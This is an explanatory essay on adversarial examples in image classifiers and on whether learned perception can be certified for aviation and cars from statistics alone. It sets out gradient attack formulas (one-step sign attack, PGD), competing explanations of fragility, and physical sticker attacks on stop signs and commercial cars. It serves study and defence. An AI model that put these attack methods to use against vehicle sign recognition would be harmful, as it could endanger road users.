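# Adversarial examples and the case against certifying learned perception on statistics alone

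## What is an adversarial example, and what is certification asked to show?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would not. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network labels a picture correctly, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the network gives the new picture a different label, often with great confidence. This matters in practice because manufacturers want to put such networks into cars, trains and aircraft to find runways, read signs and detect obstacles. Within the larger system, the network is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by training instead of writing it by hand.

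Before an aircraft with a learned component may fly, an authority has to accept that it is safe, and researchers disagree about what evidence should be enough. Some hold that good results on test images cannot be enough and ask for formal guarantees, which are proofs covering every input in a stated set. Others think that statistics, done properly, are the right tool.

### From pixels to class scores

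A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel, so 150,528 numbers in all. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class it can name. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, set out the computation layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function σ:

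zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where z₀ is the image.

A common choice for σ, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network, the input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) after one layer and (4, 1) after the next, and the output scores are 4 and −9, so the network predicts the first class. A last step called softmax usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers call the largest of these the network's "confidence", but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that a network with 99% confidence is right 99% of the time.

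The weights come from training. Software runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. A network may have millions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually.

Engineers test a trained network on labelled images kept out of training, and the share it classifies correctly is its test accuracy. An accuracy of 98% on 10,000 images means 200 mistakes, and it is an estimate of how often the network will be right on new images collected from the same source in the same way. The test counts each image once, as the camera took it, and does not include versions that differ from it by slight changes in shade.

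Whether an input is "near" the original depends on how the change is measured. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to an input under a stated measure. The maximum-change measure (‖η‖∞, where η is the list of changes) is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean measure (‖η‖₂) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One picture can be closer to the original than another on one measure and farther away on the other. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value of the 224-by-224 image by 0.01 gives a maximum change of 0.01 and a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. Changing only one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. A claim that a network withstands changes up to some ε is therefore meaningless unless the measure is stated.

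### The discovery

The first of the two 2013 papers came from research on spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers have always tried to evade. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, studied classifiers that compute a number g(x) for a file x and call the file malicious when g(x) is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file and looks for a version that makes g as small as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Since g is differentiable, the attacker can calculate the direction in which it falls fastest, take a step that way, return to the permitted region if the step went too far, and repeat. Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits and then on detectors of malware in PDF files, which proved easy to evade. They concluded that the usual ways of evaluating performance cannot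 reliably assess the security of a learning algorithm.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean norm, that made the network give x + r that label. They found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye for every network they studied and every image they tried. Other networks trained from scratch on different data also misclassified many of these altered images.

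In their results, a small network with a test error of 1.64% on handwritten digits misclassified every training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise nearly twice as large, 0.1 per pixel, produced an error rate of 0%. So there are failures close to ordinary images that a directed search finds quickly but random sampling around those images almost never finds.

The picture that made the subject famous comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the long search with a single step. For each pixel value, one computes whether raising it would increase the network's cost, and then raises or lowers it by exactly ε:

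η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost, θ the weights, x the image and y the correct label. Under the maximum-change measure this uses the whole budget on every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Their ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both. Nor had anyone painted a faint gibbon over it: the pattern of changes, shown to the network alone, came out as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

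The panda is a single image, often used in lectures. Urban, in *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, shows it under a heading about models giving only probabilistic guarantees. The paper that introduced the panda also reports error rates, which are stronger evidence. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Networks of that kind misclassify about 1% of unaltered digits.

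### How avionics software gets its approval

Certification is approval by an authority that a product meets its safety requirements. Aviation has an unusually explicit practice for certifying software, and much of the debate about neural networks borrows its terms. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The contractor who integrates the system applies for approval and has to produce the evidence. The supplier of the learned component may be a third party, and may not want to hand over the network's weights. Standards bodies such as RTCA and EUROCAE write the technical documents. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that these documents have no legal force, but regulators recognise them as acceptable ways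 to comply. For road vehicles, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), nobody certifies the equipment as such, and the maker instead shows that a new vehicle model conforms to national and international norms.

An aviation project begins by assessing what would happen if each function failed. The severity of the effects determines the function's development assurance level, from E, where failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it would be catastrophic. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, the failure of a learned runway detector counts as "major", which puts the detector at level C. The levels also correspond to maximum failure rates, down to one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures.

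For software, the main standard is DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one; an applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), by Brown, Delseny and other members of the committee that revised the standard, describes the logic of the preceding edition. Developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, those into low-level requirements and an architecture, and those into source code, which a compiler turns into the program that runs. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers run the finished program on cases they derive from the requirements.

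Coverage analysis then checks whether the testing was complete. Every requirement must have test cases, and together the tests must have exercised the structure of the code. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Suppose the system is required to warn the crew below a certain height. An auditor can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares two numbers, to the tests just above and just below that height, and to their results. The auditor can also trace the line back to the requirement that justifies it.

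Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft is attributed to a failure in software certified under this standard. That record depends largely on what counts as a failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted as designed on readings from a faulty sensor. The chain from requirement to code gives confidence that the program meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong.

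The current system already has a supplement, DO-333, for formal methods, which mathematically analyze a precise model of the software. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project report, notes that applicants can now get credit for these methods without justifying them as an alternative method. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three such techniques to a flight guidance system. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", but a proof sometimes can. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. Brown and colleagues still expected testing of the finished program to remain mandatory. People who want proofs about neural networks are therefore asking for a kind of evidence that regulators already accept for other software, where it is optional and used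 in addition to tests.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Durand and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. First, a network has millions of weights, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of any one weight on the output. Second, the weights come from example data rather than from physics or a requirement, so one would have to trace the data instead. Third, the intermediate quantities that the layers compute often correspond to nothing an engineer can name.

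In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a network that reads airport signs and treated its datasets as the high-level requirements. The written requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance and camera height, and tags link the images to these entries. An auditor can therefore verify that the data include signs in fog at Boston, but nothing links those images to particular weights, or the weights to a correct reading of the next sign in fog.

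Dmitriev and colleagues also say that the usual coverage metrics stop working for neural networks. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and one image can exercise nearly all of it. In ordinary software, full coverage helps to expose functions that nobody intended, but in a network it is easy to reach and exposes none of them. According to Brat's summary in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, EASA's first draft guidance on machine learning named the lack of any guarantee against "unintended function" as one of the difficulties.

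*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report associated with EASA as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper then treats the network's behaviour as non-deterministic, which is a mistake for the networks at issue here. Once engineers freeze the weights, as Durand and colleagues assume they do, the same image always gets the same answer. The link to the requirements is statistical because training makes correct answers likely on data like the training data but does not guarantee them on any particular input.

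### The argument for formal guarantees

Computer scientists use the word "certified" in a second sense. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "certification" of a network to mean proving something about it, typically that its answer stays the same everywhere within a distance ε of one particular image. Levy and Perl use the term more broadly and call a statistical bound a certificate. A network may have a proof for each of ten thousand images without being approved for any use. From here on, certification means only an authority's approval. A robustness certificate is a guarantee around one input, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

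The argument rests on a distinction between testing and verification that Goodfellow and Papernot drew in a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running the system in several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong grounds to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n exist, but a security guarantee requires grounds for saying that at most n exist. Goodfellow and Papernot also ask whether the claim covers only naturally occurring inputs or also inputs crafted by an attacker. They were concerned with security, and thought testing on natural inputs was sufficient for traditional applications. Applying their point to certification takes further steps, which are set out below.

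1. A network can score very well on test images and still fail on inputs very close to ones that it classifies correctly.
2. Statistical evidence, meaning a claim about failure rates inferred from a sample of inputs or a period of operation, supports conclusions only about the distribution that the sample came from.
3. For the most critical functions, the failure rates that authorities require are too low for any feasible amount of testing to measure.
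4. An authority should therefore not accept a learned component on statistics alone, and should ask for evidence that covers all inputs in a stated set.

The second and third premises address objections to the first. The claim that nearby failures rarely come up in practice is a claim about the inputs the system will meet, so by the second premise a test set from elsewhere cannot support it. A sample from real operation would, by the third premise, have to be impossibly large.

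Goodfellow and Papernot expected that guarantees for machine learning under attack would almost certainly rest on formal verification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call provable guarantees essential when a system makes high-stakes decisions autonomously. This line of thought long predates proposals to certify deep networks. The computer scientist John Rushby wrote a guide to formal methods in certification for the FAA in 1993, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. Levy and Perl agree that unsafe systems can pass benchmarks, but they would have an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and check statistically whether systems meet it. They argue that formal proofs cannot handle networks of modern size and require access to weights that suppliers keep private.

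## Why do accurate networks fail under tiny changes to their input?

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. Other explanations followed, and a certifying authority needs to know which is right. Better engineering should remove the failures if they are defects of particular networks, but if they come from training for accuracy alone, a high test score doesn't show that a network is free of them.

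### Small changes that add up

Take a classifier that computes a single score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. An attacker who adds a change η to the image shifts the score by w·η. Under the maximum-change measure no ηᵢ may be larger than ε, so the attacker does best to spend the full ε on every value and copy the sign of its weight. Every term then pushes the same way, and the shift is

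ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the mean size of a weight. The budget ε does not depend on how many values the image has, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The shift is then 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier uses the logistic function to turn its score into a probability, this shift is enough to move it from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other.

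If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂. With weights of equal size, this is 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the directed shift. A tester who tried random noise many times would therefore hardly see the score move.

Trained networks behave in much the same way. Sutton (2024), in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, reports results for networks that each tell two classes apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the median network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and a directed attack succeeded on about 90% of those. Sutton then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, of up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack. For the median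 network, only 0.17% of the vulnerable images produced any errors. At five times the size, the figure was 2.57%. On a set of traffic signs, directed attacks succeeded on 77% of the correctly classified test images, and random perturbations of up to twice the attack's size caused errors on 0.36% of the vulnerable ones.

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. In the one-step attack behind the panda, the gradient of the cost takes over the role of w. For a linear classifier that step is exactly the worst change within the budget. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% errors to 99% with ε = 0.25. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a stronger attacker takes many small steps, as Biggio and colleagues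 did, and recomputes it after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x.

J is again the cost, θ the weights and y the correct label. The step size is α, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. To force a particular wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Researchers now usually call it projected gradient descent, or PGD.

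The success of an attack that needs so little computation is itself evidence for the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked a trained network's class scores along the attack direction and found that they changed in conspicuously straight lines. They then tested a radial basis function network, a very nonlinear model that responds strongly only near stored points. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

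*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linearity assumption. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and one can count the pieces that a straight line crosses. An image and its adversarial version lay in different pieces, with significantly more nonlinearity in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation, which seems too strong. The attack needs the gradient to remain a useful guide over a distance of ε, and the gradient can change and still be useful.

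A more serious difficulty for the linear account is that evidence adds up over pixels just as attacks do. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a toy problem in which a classifier must tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. Each image has 3,072 values on a scale from −1 to 1. A simple linear classifier solves the problem and withstands a change of up to 0.9 in every value. So linearity and a large n are not enough to make a classifier fragile. The correct score must also be small compared with ε‖w‖₁, and the linear account does not explain why training on photographs produces weights that meet this condition.

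### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the reason in the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if the expected value of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image:

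E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ears and tails are features in this sense, but so is any faint texture that happens to correlate with dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the texture. If the texture predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it within the budget, the network will be both accurate and fragile.

To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and then altered its training images. For example, they would change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until the network classified it as a frog, then label it "frog". To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

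| How they chose the wrong label | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule (every dog becomes a frog, and so on) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row provides the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. There, a fixed rule labels every picture of a dog "frog", so a network that learned from visible cues would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network can get 43.7% only by learning from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real frogs.

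In one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while holding ten others to the right one. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network assigned the wrong label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A network trained on these images under the fixed rule classified 2.5% of real test images correctly. Nakkiran also used the black and white squares to show that overfitting alone can cause fragility. When the pixels contained random noise and 10% of the labels were wrong, a network was robust after one pass through the data, but failed under changes of 0.01 once it had been trained to reproduce nearly all of those labels.

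When Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with ordinary attacks, the invisible patterns influenced the new network less than the table suggests. Under the maximum-change measure, the network gave 23.7% of real images the correct label and 40.4% the label matching the visible cues. Under the Euclidean measure, it gave 33.2% the correct label and 27.3% the label matching the visible cues.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace's interpretation is that the second network partly reconstructs the first from information in the wrong labels.

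In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply to Wallace that the useful features are exactly what leaks. They add that Nakkiran's images carry the first network's answers in the same way but teach a new network almost nothing about real photographs. This is a good reply, but it depends on accepting Nakkiran's point that some adversarial examples are plain defects. They do accept it, explaining that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing defects will therefore not make the problem go away.

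Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to measure how many attacks exploit features that networks share and how many exploit a blind spot of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compare the copies' predictions before and after the attack. If those predictions also change, the attack has altered a feature that all the copies use. If they do not, it has exploited a bug. When attacks could change the image only slightly, a sizeable share of the successful ones on ordinary networks were bugs. Above a certain limit on the size of the change, most exploited features. Applying the flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training returned about 86% of images from attacks built not to transfer to other networks to their correct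 label, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks.

A replication by Crawford and colleagues also weakens another piece of the original evidence. Ilyas and colleagues filtered a dataset to keep only the features a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and tested with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked images. They think the filtered images still contain fragile features.

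Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile features are useful, arguing that truly useful features should be enough for learning good general representations.

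### Too few examples, too many dimensions

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives another cause, too little training data. A small calculation shows how this can lead to failure. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 measurements. Each measurement averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A simple learner reverses the signs of its labelled examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights w.

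Trained on ten examples, this classifier gets about 99.9% of new inputs right, but its accuracy falls to about 16% when an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.05. Trained on a hundred examples, it stays above 99% under the same attack. An engineer who looked only at test accuracy would have stopped gathering data after ten examples. At that point, most of each weight is noise that has not averaged out. This noise nearly cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who shifts each measurement by ε can change the classifier's output by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the noise in every weight.

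More data do not always help. If the attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1, the difference between the two classes disappears. If the input also has one cue that is right 90% of the time and that the attacker cannot alter, a robust classifier has to rely on that cue and accept 90% accuracy, although a classifier that did not have to resist attacks could be right almost always. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict in this way. Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own theoretical model, but they also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary training fails to find it. It is not known which of these two cases real photographs resemble. People recognise objects accurately despite these perturbations, which suggests that the conflict is not inherent to vision.

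Some arguments go further and attribute the failures to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In three dimensions, about 3% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of the radius from its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions, all but about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume lies that close to the surface. If a network's errors occupy even a small part of such a space, nearly every point may have an error close by. Some of these arguments relate the distance to the nearest error to the error rate under random noise, which matters more for real sensors. However, the theorems depend on how the data are distributed, and photographs do not fill the space of possible images evenly.

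Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the geometry of trained networks rather than assuming it. They repeatedly start from random noise and change it until a network classifies it as, for instance, a cat with over 90% confidence. Then they estimate how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one line, to the total number of dimensions, when the variation is equal in all of them. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class scored about 10, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. When the region classified as "cat" is this large, any picture of a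 dog or an aeroplane is likely to lie close to it. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from their regions, as the hypothesis predicted.

Two features of the method call for caution. First, the search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, so a network that accepts images close to the starting points will more or less automatically show a high dimension. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. Second, robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test photographs they get right, so many ordinary photographs of the class fall outside the region defined by the 90% threshold. The relation with robust accuracy is less open to these doubts, since a separate set of attacks measures that accuracy. But it is a correlation, and some other property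 of robust training could explain it.

### More features than dimensions

The newest explanation concerns how networks store information. Many researchers think a network represents a concept, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with d outputs has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. But if few concepts occur in any one image, the network can represent many more than d concepts by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

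Overlap has a price. If aᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ its direction, with length one, then reading off concept j from the layer's output h gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from other concepts. On natural images most aᵢ are zero, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many concepts slightly, choosing each sign so that they all push the reading of j in the same direction. These small effects add up inside the network just as they do in ε‖w‖₁. This suggests that perturbations look like noise because they are mixtures of many unrelated concepts.

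Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks where they could set how tightly features were packed. They used the overlaps between features to calculate the best attack in advance. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, so that features did not need to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

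Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlap of classes and the side effects of attacks on other classes was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of normal test images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. So the explanation fits the less accurate network much better than the accurate one, which is the kind an applicant would submit. Training can also make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

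Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think the primary cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 numbers, increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacked inputs reduced superposition. Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could run only the second kind of test on it, and with an indirect measure. More robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to break down into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network built for that purpose. This is consistent with robust networks having less superposition, but it doesn't show whether superposition made the other networks fragile.

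The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) is similarly cautious, noting that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not by itself show that overlap causes the weakness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the overlap explanation with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Training on attacked inputs makes a network give up its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. If that is right, the two explanations describe one process, and fragile features are at least part of the reason networks' features overlap so much.

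### Other networks and human eyes

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that an attack computed on one network often works on others, which is called transfer. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore weak protection. Transfer also means that an engineer who adds a second network for redundancy, the standard answer to unreliable parts, cannot assume that the two will fail independently. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks trained from different random starting points and attacked only one, the combination still got 87.9% of the altered digits wrong.

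Each explanation accounts for why attacks transfer between networks in its own way. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear one both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared fragile features. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were most often fooled by attacks made on the original network. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer depended on whether separately trained networks arranged their overlapping directions alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the input features were unrelated, 33% when they came in correlated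 pairs, and 98% when correlations among all of them forced nearly the same arrangement every time. These results fit fairly well with the idea that attacks transfer to the extent that the data lead different networks to the same solution. Nakkiran's attacks, which exploit the peculiarities of one network, hardly transfer.

These errors count as failures by the standard of human vision. Salvatore and colleagues observe that after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. They found that even the most robust networks they studied assigned vastly more images to a given class than people would, and that only the few classes with the lowest-dimensional regions showed some likeness to human perception. However, Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that perturbations designed to transfer between networks can also mislead people who see the picture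 only briefly. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a person's. Nobody has run the equivalent of PGD on a human visual system, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though there is little doubt that it exists.

### Where the explanations agree

All of these accounts fit the observation that the dangerous changes lie in particular directions, which a search can compute but random sampling almost never hits. They also agree that ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it does not require resistance to attack, Ilyas and colleagues that it does not favour sturdy features over fragile ones, and Gorton and Lewis that it keeps interference low on average but not in the worst case. Hardly anyone still defends a single cause. Stevinson and colleagues describe the field as recognising several contributing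 factors, and suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the weakness comes from the data and how much from the network, and about whether superposition explains much of it in accurate, full-sized classifiers. The most important practical disagreement is over the remedy. Overfitting calls for more data or earlier stopping, and superposition might call for larger networks or networks that represent fewer features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, none of these will be enough, because the labels don't contain the human notion of when two pictures are "the same". Engineers would then have to specify in training which changes to an image a network should ignore.

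## Do these failures occur on real sensors, and do they matter when nobody attacks?

The attacks described so far alter the pixel values in an image file. Someone who wants to fool a passing car usually cannot do that and has to alter an object in the street instead. The car's camera then photographs the object from changing distances and angles, in changing light. Researchers disagreed at first about whether adversarial examples could work under these conditions. They still disagree about whether the failures matter for safety when nobody is attacking.

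### Altered road signs

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues first demonstrated a physical-world attack in 2016, but Lu and colleagues soon objected that such attacks did not easily survive realistic changes to the image.

The best-known physical attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern computed to work under a range of viewing conditions. The target network gave the wrong label they had chosen for 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. The stickers are plainly visible, but a driver would still read the sign correctly.

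The target was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a street scene. Lu and colleagues tried the altered signs on detectors and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the signs did not fool them. Other researchers later built attacks that hide signs from detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

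### Tests on commercial cars

A regulator can't judge how common the weakness is from one success on one car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks aimed to stop the cars from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the attack stickers against two public detectors and relied on the stickers also working on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), which makes five functions to attack and, with three attacks and two detectors, 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage.

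The cars recognised every unaltered sign, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between academic networks. However, the two attacks that fooled the car had transferred in only 18.9% and 46.1% of cases in their original papers, so they were more effective against this product than against the academic networks.

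Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is that the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack hides it with probability 0.9 each time, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so one with a 10% chance of detection each time succeeds about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

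Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on that function, and the vulnerable car did remember them. The test conditions also favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, rather than less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had many more chances than usual to detect the sign. An attacker who could experiment on the target car would probably do better than one who relied on transfer. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all the sales of five brands based on tests of four models.

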